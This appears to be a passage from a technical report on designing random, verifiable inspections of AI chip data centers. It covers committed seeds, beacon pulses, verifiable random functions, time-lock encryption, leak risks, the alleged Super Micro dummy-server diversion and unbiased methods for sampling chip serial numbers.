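| The inspectorate computes the site before rᵢ exists | Inspectorate | The result depends only on its own secret, so it can pick a secret that selects the site it wants |
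| The state fixes the list after rᵢ is public | Inspectorate | It knows how each change would affect the draw and can ask for "corrections" that lead to the site it wants |
| The state fixes the list after seeing kᵢ | State | It gives the selected number to a harmless site |
| The state supplies rᵢ after seeing kᵢ | State | It tries numbers until one selects a harmless site |
| The inspectorate opens kᵢ before the team arrives | State | It computes the destination and prepares the site |

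A commitment published after step 4 or 5 would have the same flaw as one published after step 3. A state that had stolen kᵢ could also exploit a late list without waiting for the inspectorate to open anything.

### The state's number or a beacon pulse

The state's own number is enough for two parties who distrust each other, but it does not protect other members of the agreement if the two collude. A beacon pulse does, as long as neither side can learn or influence it early. The safest rule uses both, with the state publishing rᵢ first and the pulse pᵢ following:

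xᵢ = HMAC(kᵢ; i, L, rᵢ, pᵢ).

This order also limits what a state could do with a stolen kᵢ. Otherwise, the state could choose an rᵢ that sent inspectors to a harmless site. Because the pulse comes later, the state could foresee the destination but not change it.

No formula can stop a corrupt inspectorate from simply telling the state where its team is going.

### When the inspectorate dislikes the result

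The inspectorate learns the destination first, so it is now the side that can profit from selective abort. It can compute the site, cancel the trip because of a sick inspector or a missed flight, and wait for the next slot. Suppose it wants to visit one military laboratory among the 40 sites. An honest draw selects the laboratory 2.5 percent of the time. If the inspectorate can discard draws until it has made ten, its chance of getting the laboratory is

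1 − (39/40)¹⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

Protecting a friendly operator is even easier. Over 12 slots, a given site has a 26 percent chance of being drawn at least once. If the inspectorate may cancel one trip without explanation, it can cancel the first trip to that site. The site would then be inspected only if it were drawn at least twice, which has a 3.5 percent chance of happening.

The simplest remedy is to require the inspectorate to open every slot by a fixed deadline, whether or not an inspection took place. For the March slot, it might have to publish k₃ by 1 April. Everyone can then see where the inspectors should have gone, even if they cancelled a trip to a friendly operator's site.

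The agreement can also limit what the inspectorate gains from cancelling. If it allowed two cancellations a year, an inspectorate looking for the laboratory would get three draws and a 7 percent chance of drawing it. A better rule would require a postponed team to visit the same site during the next slot, with the secret sealed until the team arrives, so that cancelling would delay the visit but not produce a new draw.

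An inspectorate could still refuse to open a slot or claim to have lost the secret. The unopened commitment would prove that the inspectorate broke the rule, but would not reveal which site it avoided.

### Sealing the secrets with time-lock encryption

Time-lock encryption makes a message unreadable until a set time. After that, anyone can read it, and even its author cannot prevent this. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a working version based on drand. When announcing quicknet, drand (2023) explained that users know in advance which message its members will sign for any future pulse. They do not know the signature, which will serve as the decryption key.

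Let s be the drand members' joint secret key and P = sG their public key, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can turn a pulse's number into another point, Q. The signature on that number is sQ. The scheme also needs a pairing, a function e that combines two points so that e(aG, bQ) = e(G, Q)^(ab). To lock a message, the inspectorate picks a random number t, publishes T = tG and masks the message with a value derived from e(P, Q)^t. Once the signature is public, anyone can compute the same value, because

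e(P, Q)^t = e(G, Q)^(st) = e(T, sQ).

The inspectorate can do this without the drand members' cooperation or knowledge. In tests by Gailly and colleagues, a desktop processor took about two milliseconds per encryption.

For the March slot, the inspectorate would publish C₃ in December, along with a copy of k₃ locked until the first pulse of April. If it cancelled the March trip and refused to explain, anyone could still compute the site in April. The inspectorate could cheat by locking a meaningless number in place of k₃. Nobody would notice before April, but the mismatch with C₃ would then be public proof of a violation.

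The scheme weakens secrecy because all 12 locked secrets would be public from December, and a group of drand members large enough to produce signatures could read them immediately. That took 13 of 23 nodes when Gailly and colleagues wrote. If the inspected state controlled or hacked that many, it could compute each destination as soon as its rᵢ appeared. A powerful enough quantum computer could also break the encryption.

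To reduce this risk, the inspectorate can first encrypt each secret with the public key of a neutral depositary, such as an international court, and then lock the result. An attacker would need to defeat both layers, but the depositary would have to cooperate when it was time to open the secret.

The network may also shut down. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, the members would then delete their keys, and nobody could open messages locked until a later date. The inspectorate would still have to open each slot by the ordinary deadline.

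An older approach needs no network. The author hides the message behind a long calculation like that of a delay function, but it is hard to predict how long the calculation will take. The cryptographer Ron Rivest published such a puzzle in 1999 and expected it to last 35 years, but two teams solved it in 2019. Gailly and colleagues recount that one solution took three and a half years on an ordinary processor and the other took two months on specialized hardware. With the same difference in speed, a puzzle meant to last a year would be solved in about 17 days. It would be risky to assume that a state with advanced data centers has only slow hardware.

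For most agreements, a deadline for the inspectorate to open its secret is enough. Time-lock encryption adds evidence about the site if the inspectorate refuses, but it also gives an attacker something to steal from the first day.

### Slots without an inspection

An inspectorate that can make only four visits a year should not schedule them in four known months, because the state would be safe from inspection in the other eight. It could pick the four months in secret, but after the fourth visit the state would know that it was safe for the rest of the year.

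The draw can also determine whether an inspection takes place. With 40 sites, the inspectorate divides xᵢ by 120 instead of 40. A remainder from 0 to 39 selects a site, and a remainder from 40 to 119 means no inspection. Each slot then has a one in three chance of an inspection, whatever happened in earlier slots, so the state cannot use past inspections to predict when the next will occur.

The inspectorate would make four visits a year on average, but the number would vary. Staff and money for seven visits would be enough in 98 percent of years, and in about one year in 130 there would be no visits. This variation barely reduces the chance of detection. If a state cheats at two of its 40 sites throughout the year, inspectors have an 18 percent chance of visiting at least one of them, compared with 19 percent if they always made exactly four visits, each to a different site.

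The inspectorate must also open empty slots. Otherwise, it could discard an unwelcome draw by claiming the slot was empty, and nobody could tell.

### Repeat visits and unequal chances

If each of 12 slots led to a visit, the chance that at least one of the 40 sites was visited more than once would be 84 percent. Repeat visits may look like harassment, and they leave less time for other sites. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) avoid repeats in *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* by removing each selected firm from the list before drawing the next.

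For chips, this would create a hiding place. Once inspectors had visited a data center, its operator could fill it with undeclared chips and be safe until the list was reset. A shorter exclusion, such as two months, reduces the opportunity but does not eliminate it. To apply one, the inspectorate adds a counter j to the keyed hash:

xᵢ,ⱼ = HMAC(kᵢ; i, L, rᵢ, j).

The draw starts with j = 0 and raises j by one whenever the result is an excluded site. The state can later repeat the same steps. The lists of all sites and of excluded sites must both be final before rᵢ appears.

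Published weights are a compromise. Suppose ten large data centers each have a weight of 3 and thirty small ones each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 60, so the inspectorate divides xᵢ by 60 and uses the remainder to pick a site. Remainders 0, 1 and 2 select the first large site, remainders 3, 4 and 5 select the second, and so on. Each large site has a 5 percent chance per draw and each small one has a 1.7 percent chance. The agreement could also lower a large site's weight from 3 to 1 for a few months after a visit, making a quick return less likely but still possible.

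The inspectorate cannot secretly raise the chance of a visit to the military laboratory, because the weights are public. But a cheating state can also see from the weights which sites inspectors are least likely to visit, so even the smallest sites need a meaningful chance of being drawn.

In Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, Felten suggests a way to keep some selection preferences secret. In his example, airport officials always search passengers on a confidential list and search everyone else with 5 percent probability. A searched passenger can confirm that officials followed the rule without learning whether the reason was the list or chance. An inspectorate could protect informants the same way by committing to a confidential list of suspicious sites before the draw. The agreement would have to limit the list's length, or the inspectorate could add any site it liked. The method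 needs more cryptography than a keyed hash.

### What earlier openings reveal

If the inspectorate generated the 12 secrets independently, the state can learn nothing about k₃ from k₁ and k₂. The rules of the draw may still help it predict where inspectors will go. If inspectors never return to a site within the year, then after eleven visits the state knows that the twelfth will be to one of the remaining 29 sites.

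A poor random number generator would be much worse. Suppose the inspectorate generated all 12 secrets with a program that started from the time of day. The state could try every possible starting time, compute the resulting secrets and compare their hashes with the commitments. It would know all 12 within minutes, before the inspectorate had opened any. The inspectorate should therefore combine hardware generators from different makers or throw dice. Each 256-bit secret needs 78 throws of a ten-sided die.

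### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) can replace the 12 separate secrets with one key. Only the key holder can compute the function's output, but anyone can check it once the key holder releases a proof. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan combined unpredictability with verifiability in *Verifiable Random Functions* (1999). Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues specify versions for practical use in RFC 9381, *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, which is an informational document, not an official internet standard.

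The inspectorate generates a secret key SK and a public key PK, and publishes PK before the year begins. For each slot, after the state has supplied rᵢ, it computes

xᵢ = VRF_hash(SK; i, L, rᵢ)

and uses xᵢ to select the site as before. On arrival, it hands over a proof πᵢ. The state runs a checking program on PK, the inputs and πᵢ, which either rejects the proof or returns xᵢ. The inspectorate never reveals SK, so it can use the same key for the next slot.

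In the elliptic-curve version, the secret key is a number a, and the public key is the point Y = aB, where B is a fixed point. Anyone can convert the slot's inputs into a point Q. The inspectorate computes Γ = aQ, and the hash of Γ is the output. It then has to show that the same a produced both Y and Γ, without revealing a. It takes a new secret number u, hashes Y, Q, Γ, uB and uQ into a number c, and computes z = u + ca. The proof consists of Γ, c and z, which take up 80 bytes in one common variant. The state calculates

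zB − cY and zQ − cΓ.

If the inspectorate was honest, these equal uB and uQ, and hashing them with the other points gives c again.

For a given public key and input, the inspectorate can prove only one output. This is essential because a second valid output would let it choose between two sites. Goldberg and colleagues warn that their RSA version guarantees this only if the key holder generated the key honestly. An inspection agreement should therefore use the elliptic-curve version and turn on its optional check of the public key. With that check, the inspectorate cannot steer the output even by generating its key maliciously, as long as rᵢ was unpredictable when it published the key.

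#### Key theft

A thief who copies the VRF key can compute every destination as soon as its rᵢ appears, for as long as the key remains in use, while one who copies a single slot's secret learns only that slot's destination. Separate secrets lose this advantage if all 12 are on the same computer, so the inspectorate should store them separately and destroy leftover copies after use. If it discovers a theft, it can publish a new VRF key or new commitments for any slot whose rᵢ has not yet appeared.

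A programming mistake can also expose the VRF key. If the software uses the same u for two proofs, the state can subtract one z from the other and solve for the key a. In the last draft of the specification, Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues (2022) warned that predictable or unevenly distributed values of u could reveal the key after several proofs. The software should therefore derive u from the key and the input by one of their methods.

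#### Reuse

Each committed secret can be used only once, because opening it makes it public. Reusing k₃ for April would let the state work out the April destination in March. A VRF key can serve any number of slots, since the outputs of unopened slots still look random to someone who has seen earlier outputs and proofs. This is convenient but saves little data, because an agency running 12 slots a year for each of 50 states would need only 600 commitments, or about 19 kilobytes.

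An inspectorate could also use a keyed hash to derive its slot secrets from one master key, then commit to each secret. It would have only one key to store, but a thief who copied that key would learn every slot's secret, as with a VRF.

#### Simplicity

The committed-seed protocol needs only a hash function, and officials can compare the results of several independent programs. A VRF requires elliptic-curve arithmetic and a longer security review. The security firm NCC Group notes that an ordinary digital signature is not a safe substitute for a VRF, because some signature methods allow several valid signatures on the same message. An inspectorate could try them until one selected its preferred site.

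Time-lock encryption also works better with separate secrets than with a VRF. The inspectorate can lock k₃ in December, before anyone knows the March site, but it cannot lock the VRF proof for March until r₃ has appeared. By then it knows the result and may refuse to lock the proof. Locking the VRF key itself would eventually reveal the result for every slot that used it.

Separate secrets are therefore better for a few dozen inspections a year. A VRF makes more sense for an agency that runs draws every day and already has secure hardware for its keys.

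### From proposals to practice

No inspection regime appears to have used a committed-seed protocol or a VRF to choose its sites. New START let the inspecting state choose freely, and the OPCW runs its draw on its own computers. In their survey of related work, Perry and Zhukov describe cryptographic commitments in arms control as proposals. The earliest proposal they mention is from 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that NATO and the Soviet Union use them to declare their conventional forces in Europe.

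The components have seen more use. Blockchains such as Algorand use VRFs to choose participants for certain tasks, and drand's members have produced signed pulses for years. Ansari rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centers as feasible now. The committed-seed protocol would add only simple software and a place to publish the values.

The closest proposal for on-site inspections comes from Li and colleagues, who want to check companies' reported carbon emissions. A country gives an international verifier a numbered list of firms, and the two use a commitment scheme to jointly generate the random numbers that select firms from it. The country therefore learns the selection at least as soon as the verifier does. In their protocol, the verifier also reveals its committed value first, so the country can work out the selection and abort before revealing its own.

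Advance warning matters less in the emissions setting. Meters in the chimneys sign each hour's emissions data, and the firm has to store these records securely before the draw, so it cannot rewrite last year's measurements after learning it was selected. But a data center operator with the same warning could bring missing chips back before the inspectors arrived.

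## Keeping the destination secret until arrival

The committed-seed protocol stops the state from computing the destination, but the inspectorate's staff and travel arrangements can still reveal it. Once the inspectorate knows the site, someone has to arrange travel and drive the team there.

### What a leak costs

Suppose 30 percent of draws leak early enough for the operator in the example of the 200 missing chips to bring those chips back. Inspectors find nothing in those cases, so the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to

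0.7 × 0.952 ≈ 0.67.

Checking more chips hardly helps. With 300 chips instead of 150, the figure is still just under 70 percent, because inspectors cannot find a gap that the operator has already filled.

A permanent spy does more damage than occasional leaks. With four rounds of four visits a year and no leaks, inspectors have about a 55 percent chance within a year of catching the state that cheats at two of its 40 sites. If each round separately has a 30 percent chance of leaking, the chance of catching the state falls to 42 percent in one year but reaches 89 percent over four. If there is instead a 30 percent chance that the state has a spy who passes on every destination, the chance of catching it is 67 percent over four years and can't exceed 70 percent however long inspections continue.

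Leaks are hard to notice because a site that has prepared well looks like a compliant one. The inspectorate can check whether a site's power use or truck traffic changed between the draw and the visit. It can also tell each of several officials a different false destination and see which site starts preparing. The team still goes to the site that was drawn, so this test does not affect the draw.

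### From the draw to the gate

| Step | What the state may learn | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Required notice | The date, the airport and perhaps the site | Announce only the arrival and name the site at the gate |
| Visas | Who is coming and roughly when | Give every inspector a visa for the whole year |
| Flights | The airport, and so the region | Keep a team in each region |
| Team and equipment | The size and type of site | Send the same team and equipment every time |
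| Drivers and escorts | The route | Give directions one turn at a time |
| Phones and messages | The team's position, or a burst of activity at headquarters | Leave personal phones behind and send messages on a fixed schedule |
| Inspectorate staff | Whatever they know | Tell fewer people, and tell them later |

The inspectorate cannot hide everything. Airlines often send passenger details to the destination country before landing, and the pilot of a private plane normally files a flight plan that names the destination airport. Host officials may also have to take part. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes a US export check that BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out together at a company in Singapore in June 2025. Nothing suggests that anyone leaked that visit, but joint checks give officials of two governments the opportunity to leak.

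Guards do not need advance notice if every declared site has to admit anyone with an inspector's credentials. But all 40 sites then need staff on call day and night who can receive a team, although most will seldom see one. Inspectors can take their safety training once a year instead of at the gate.

### United Nations inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program. Inspectors had the right to visit sites without notice. They chose sites using intelligence rather than a random draw, but they also needed to keep destinations secret.

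The commission planned many visits from Bahrain and limited who knew the destination. Inspectors assumed that Iraqi intelligence was listening to their rooms and telephones in Baghdad. American investigators who went to Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that its security services had tried to learn the inspectors' plans. The Iraqi escorts who traveled with the teams could also see which road a convoy took and warn the sites along it.

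Official reports from the period also describe delays at the gate. In June 1991, Iraq kept nuclear inspectors out of a barracks for three days, and the equipment they wanted to see was gone when they got in. A few days later, guards stopped the team at another base, near Fallujah. Trucks carrying machines for enriching uranium drove out while Iraqi personnel fired into the air, but the inspectors photographed the convoy.

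At Fallujah, the machines were still there when the team arrived, so Iraq had to remove them in plain view, which gave the inspectors evidence even though they did not get the machines that day. At a data center, the same delay could leave no evidence, because 200 chips fit in a few dozen bags. An agreement should therefore let inspectors watch every exit as soon as they arrive, even while the two sides argue about access, and should treat a long delay as a refused inspection.

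### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

A US criminal case shows how people might prepare for an inspection of AI chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China in violation of US export controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants allegedly helped send many of them to China in unmarked boxes.

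The manufacturer's own compliance staff wanted to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in places where the buyer claimed to store the real ones. The Department of Justice published photographs of some of the replicas in a rented warehouse, where they stood for an August 2025 audit.

Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again when the US Department of Commerce inspected. Beforehand, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the inspection to December 2025.

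The indictment also alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits and helped produce false leases that made the buyer's data centers look large enough for its purchases. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports a further claim that an auditor received photos and videos of the dummies while enjoying entertainment elsewhere at the buyer's expense. A corrupt inspector could undermine a treaty inspection in the same way, or sell its destination in advance.

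Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and Sun's plea does not establish every detail of the indictment.

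Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it had also been investigating the company. The ministry complained of limited cooperation, but Super Micro said it had been responsive.

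#### What the case shows about advance notice

The Department of Justice does not say how much notice the buyer received. If the allegations are true, though, the people who prepared the warehouse knew that inspectors were coming and had enough time to relabel the dummies. They may not have needed long, because they already had dummies from the August audit. An operator that expects inspections can prepare dummies months ahead and leave only the labeling for the last few hours.

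Keeping the destination secret would have helped less in this case than keeping the date secret. The buyer stored its purchases in a few known places, so it could guess where inspectors would go. A surprise visit might have caught the dummies with the wrong labels or still in storage. But if correctly labelled dummies had stood in the warehouse all year, even inspectors who came by surprise would have had to test whether the servers worked.

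### How much time an operator needs

Whether a given notice period is safe depends on what the operator has to do. Suppose the site's 10,000 chips belong in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, so the 200 missing chips correspond to 25 servers. The real servers are in another building, an hour away by truck. Two technicians need half an hour to remove a server or to install one, and one person needs five minutes to change its labels. With 40 technicians who first remove all the servers and then install them, the preparations take roughly this long:

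| Preparation | 25 missing servers | All 1,250 servers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the real servers back | 3 hours | 64 hours |
| Install dummies stored at the site | 1 hour | 32 hours |
| Relabel dummies already in the racks | 5 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

These times are assumptions, and the parties to an agreement should replace them with measurements from a trial at a working data center. They don't include the time to reconnect the network and test the machines, but neither step is necessary for a dummy.

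With the day's warning that New START allowed, a data center operator could bring back the 25 servers with 21 hours to spare, and the 12 hours that Scher and colleagues suggest would also be enough. With two hours' warning, the operator could not bring back the real servers but could still install 25 dummies. Shorter notice can therefore prevent an operator from returning distant chips in time, but inspectors still need tests that a dummy would fail.

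Large-scale cheating takes longer to hide. Even with a day's notice, the operator could not return all 1,250 servers or install that many dummies. It could prepare in time only if the dummies were already in place.

### Drawing the site after landing

The inspectorate can shorten the warning by sending the team before anyone can know which site it will inspect. Suppose the state's 40 sites lie in eight regions of five sites each. The inspectorate uses one committed secret to draw a region, and the team flies there. It then uses a second secret and a beacon pulse that appears after the team lands to select one of the five sites.

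Every site still has the same chance, since 1/8 × 1/5 = 1/40. If the regions differ in size, the first draw has to give a region with ten sites twice the chance of a region with five.

Even the head of the inspectorate can't leak the destination during the flight, because the pulse needed to compute it does not exist until the team has landed. If the pulse were already public, a spy with the secret could compute the site even if the inspectorate had promised not to do so yet. A delayed flight brings back this risk, because the pulse appears on time while the team is still in the air.

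Publishing the exact time of the pulse in advance would tell the state when to expect inspectors. The inspectorate can instead include the time in its commitment:

Cᵢ = H(i, kᵢ, tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the time of the pulse for slot i. At the gate it opens both kᵢ and tᵢ, so it still cannot pick a convenient pulse afterwards. The draw uses the last list that the state signed before tᵢ.

The landing still reveals which region the state should prepare. If the team needs two hours to reach the gate, a cheating operator in that region has two hours to prepare. It doesn't need to know which of the five sites was drawn, because it can prepare every time inspectors land nearby. If two-thirds of slots yield no inspection and the team learns this only after landing, one landing in 15 leads to an inspection of any particular site in the region. The operator would then have to prepare about 15 times for each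 real visit, interrupting its work and giving satellites and informants more chances to notice.

This method is expensive. With 12 slots a year, the team makes 12 trips for an average of four inspections. Permanent teams would avoid the landings, but eight teams of six would require 48 inspectors. They would also live in the inspected state, whose intelligence services could watch or recruit them.

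### Splitting the secret among officials

After the pulse appears, anyone who holds the second secret can compute the site as soon as the team leader can. A spy at headquarters could then warn the operator while the team is still on the road. To prevent this, the inspectorate can split the secret into five shares, so that any three are enough to recover it. A group of states can split its contributions to a joint random number in the same way.

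Three members of the team could each carry one share of the secret, with two spare shares kept at headquarters. The team would combine three shares only after the pulse had appeared. This also avoids sending the secret to the team by radio or telephone, unless a member loses a share.

Suppose each official independently has a 5 percent chance of being a spy. If one official holds the whole secret, the chance that a spy has it is 5 percent. With the split, at least three of the five officials must be spies to reconstruct it, and the chance of that is about 0.12 percent. Requiring all five shares would be safer still, but visits would often fail. If each official also had a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, at least one share would be missing in 23 percent of cases.

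The calculation fails if one government can place several spies among the officials, so no group of allied states should supply three of the five. Because the computer that creates the secret holds all of it before the split, it should have no network connection, and officials should destroy its memory afterwards. Once the team has recovered the secret, its members know the destination, so they should not use their phones until they arrive.

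### Freezing equipment

On arrival, the inspectors can order a freeze. Until it ends, nobody may bring chips or servers into the building, take them out, move them between rooms or change their labels. This stops the operator from continuing its preparations while the team checks in. The inspectors have to watch all the doors and loading docks at the same time, so a site with six exits needs at least six people or cameras before the inspection can begin.

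A freeze that starts when the team lands would also cover the journey, but it would have to apply to all five sites in the region, or it would reveal the destination. Without inspectors on site, the agreement would depend on cameras and seals that the operator cannot alter unnoticed. Camera recordings in the Super Micro case suggest that such evidence can be valuable, but inspectors would have to review it during the visit to act in time.

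The cost to an honest operator depends mainly on how long the freeze lasts. If each site has 10,000 chips and 5 percent need repair each year, a one-day freeze delays one or two replacements per site. Delaying a delivery of several thousand new chips would cost more. The operator could leave the chips sealed in the delivery truck, watched by inspectors, until the check ends. The freeze needs an exception for people during fires and medical emergencies, but it should still cover any equipment they carry.

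## Drawing serial numbers inside the facility

Suppose inspectors will check 150 of the 20,000 chips listed at a data center. The operator has secretly moved 400 of the chips (2 percent) to another building, so a fair draw again has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The operator can still escape detection if the sampling program favors some chips, or if inspectors accept false labels or the operator's excuses for chips it can't show them.

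### The order of the visit

1. Inspectors take up positions at every exit and order the freeze.
2. The operator hands over the chip list it committed to before the visit. The inspectors' computer recomputes the Merkle root, counts the entries and checks that the serial numbers are in strictly ascending order.
3. The two sides make the seed together, for example by throwing dice.
4. Each side computes the sample on its own computer, and they compare the 150 serial numbers.
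5. Inspectors go to the racks, and the operator has to show them each chip within a time limit.
6. Inspectors identify each chip and put a numbered seal on it, so that the operator cannot move it to another rack and present it again under a different number.

The seed has to come after the first two steps. Colorado makes one seed for election audits across the state, but *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a paper on auditing methods, suggests it may be safer to make a separate seed at each polling place once the ballots are in their final order. Inspectors should not reuse the random number used to choose the site, because the operator may learn it at the gate, before the freeze takes effect.

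The list should give each chip's room, rack, server and slot, and the operator should commit to these along with the serial number. *k-Cut* (2018), another paper on ballot audits, points out that officials who have drawn a ballot's number may still have to search or count through a stack to find the ballot. Likewise, if the 20,000 chips are in 2,500 servers of eight, inspectors who had only a serial number would have to rely on the operator to lead them to the chip.

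Inspectors also need to draw individual chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by limiting inspections to "randomly chosen chips/racks", which inspectors would check for signs that someone has tampered with the remote monitoring. Whole racks or servers are quicker to check but make a much weaker sample than a similar number of chips drawn separately. If the operator has removed 50 complete servers, drawing 19 servers (152 chips) has only a 32 percent chance of finding one missing. Drawing 150 separate chips raises the chance to 95 percent, but inspectors have to visit about 146 servers.

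### Turning the seed into a sample

A computer can generate as many random numbers as it needs by hashing the seed together with a counter. According to *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018), the ballot-selection programs of the statistician Philip Stark and the cryptographer Ron Rivest both do this with SHA-256. The computer can then use these numbers to select 150 chips in several ways.

#### Remainders

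Eastlake's method for choosing the IETF's committee divides each hash by the number of people still on the list. In its example with 25 volunteers, the first hash leaves a remainder of 16, and adding one gives position 17, which is Lee's. The program then removes Lee and divides the second hash by 24. A draw of chips would divide by 20,000, then 19,999, and so on. Always dividing by 20,000 would create a 43 percent chance of drawing some chip twice within 150 picks, so the rules would have to require the program to skip repeats.

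Choosing items by remainder gives them unequal chances when the random numbers are too short. Suppose a program chooses among 100 items, numbered 0 to 99, by dividing a random byte by 100 and taking the remainder. A byte has 256 possible values. Three of them (10, 110 and 210) select item 10, but only two (70 and 170) select item 70. Items 0 to 55 have three values each and items 56 to 99 have two, so each of the first 56 items is 50 percent more likely to be chosen than any of the other 44.

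With two bytes and 20,000 chips, the first 5,536 entries are a third more likely to be drawn than the rest. An operator that knew this would remove its 400 chips from the later entries, but this would lower the chance of detection only from 95 to 94 percent. With a list of 100,000 chips, however, the same program could never draw the last 34,464, because two bytes have only 65,536 values. The operator could safely remove all of those chips.

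Using the whole hash fixes this. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and when a program divides it by 20,000, the favored entries are more likely to be drawn by less than one part in 10⁷².

#### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling removes even that tiny difference by discarding numbers that would make the chances unequal. In the one-byte example, the program discards every value from 200 to 255, divides any other value by 100, and uses the remainder to pick an item. Each item then corresponds to exactly two values.

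*Random problems with R* (Ottoboni and Stark, 2018) recommends a method that needs no division. The program takes just enough random bits to cover the list and discards any number that is too high. For 20,000 chips it takes 15 bits, which can represent 32,768 numbers, and discards about 39 percent of them. This gives every chip exactly the same chance of selection, but both sides' programs must treat discarded numbers the same way, or they will select different chips.

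#### Shuffling

A program can also shuffle the whole list, for example by giving every entry a random number and sorting by those numbers, and then keep the first 150 entries. This takes 20,000 random numbers instead of about 150, so it demands more of the random number generator.

*Random Sampling* (Stark and Ottoboni, 2018) shows that many common generators cannot meet that demand, because a generator can't produce more different results than it has internal states. A generator with 32 bits of state has about 4.3 billion states, too few to produce all of the more than 6 billion possible orders of 13 items. The Mersenne Twister, the default in Python, R and many other packages, has far more states, but it can still produce fewer than 1 percent of the possible orders of 2,084 items.

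This limit is less serious for an inspection than it sounds. Even a 256-bit seed can reach only about 10⁷⁷ of the roughly 10³⁸² possible samples of 150 chips from 20,000, but an operator cannot compute 10⁷⁷ samples to find chips that seldom appear. Stark and Ottoboni looked for a bias in the Mersenne Twister large enough to detect in about 100,000 repetitions and had not found one. They still recommend cryptographic generators and advise against shuffling a whole population to draw a small sample.

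#### Ranking by hash

Rivest's *Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (2018) describes a method that gives each item a "ticket number" computed from the seed and the item itself. The program hashes the seed together with each chip's serial number and selects the 150 chips with the smallest hashes. Nearly all of the selected hashes will begin with 00 or 01. Rivest estimates that a typical laptop computes about a million SHA-256 hashes a second, so hashing all 20,000 serial numbers takes about a fiftieth of a second.

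The order of the list does not affect the draw, because a chip's hash depends only on the seed and its serial number. Removing an entry also leaves the remaining chips ranked by hash in the same order. The sample changes only if the removed chip was in it, in which case the chip ranked 151st replaces it.

If the draw uses remainders, leaving one harmless chip off the list produces an entirely new sample. With ranking, an operator that knew the seed would have to leave off the missing chips that the draw had selected, three on average, and any missing chips that replaced them. Even then, the operator must not know the seed before it commits to the list, or it could take away 400 chips with large hashes without changing the sample.

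Ranking by hash also exposes duplicate entries. If the operator hides its 400 missing chips by listing 400 others twice, a draw by position has only about a 2 percent chance of picking both entries for the same chip. Ranking puts those two entries next to each other, because they have the same serial number and therefore the same hash. The sample then has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such pair.

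The drawback is that someone has to hash every serial number. If the operator reveals only the Merkle root of its list, inspectors cannot do this themselves, and the operator would have to give them a zero-knowledge proof that it had found the 150 smallest hashes.

| Method | Does list order affect the result? | Can the list stay hidden? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | Yes | Yes | Short random numbers favor some entries |
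| Rejection sampling | Yes | Yes | Programs handle discarded numbers differently |
| Shuffling | Yes | Yes | A weak generator cannot produce most orders |
| Ranking by hash | No | Only with a complicated proof | Programs spell serial numbers differently |

Ranking is the best choice if inspectors may read the list, even if only on a computer that stays in the building. Otherwise, taking the remainders of full hashes is simple and accurate enough.

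### Errors in ordinary sampling software

The familiar statistics programs that inspectors might prefer can contain errors. Ottoboni and Stark found one in R, a program that many statisticians use. To choose from a list, R generated a random fraction between 0 and 1, multiplied it by the length of the list and rounded down. The fraction could usually take only about 4.3 billion values, which did not divide evenly among the entries.

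The possible error grows with the length of the list. In a list of a million entries, the most likely entry could be up to 0.04 percent more likely to be drawn than the least likely. In a list of close to two billion, it could be almost twice as likely. Stark and Ottoboni describe a simulation by Duncan Murdoch with about 1.7 billion entries, in which R chose odd numbers about 60 percent of the time. For 20,000 chips, the difference would be less than 0.001 percent, which is far too small to help an operator.

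The correction creates a more practical problem for inspections, because the same seed can select different chips in two versions of R. R Project (2019) announced a new default method in response to the finding and kept the old one available so that users could reproduce earlier results. If the inspectorate had a new version and the operator an old one, each could honestly accuse the other of a false result. An agreement should therefore specify the calculation itself, not just name a program.

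### Reaching the chips

If five teams of inspectors each need ten minutes per chip, they will take five hours to check all 150 chips in the sample. An operator that knows the whole sample from the start has hours to prepare for the last checks. It cannot bring missing chips in through the guarded exits, but it can put their labels on other chips. It needs only about three false labels, one for each missing chip in the sample.

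The inspectors can prevent this by revealing the sample gradually. They reuse the committed-seed protocol from the site draw, so only the inspectorate can compute which chips to check. A team names a serial number only after it has walked to the rack and can see the servers. At the end of the visit, the inspectorate reveals its secret, and the operator checks that the teams asked for the chips that the draw selected.

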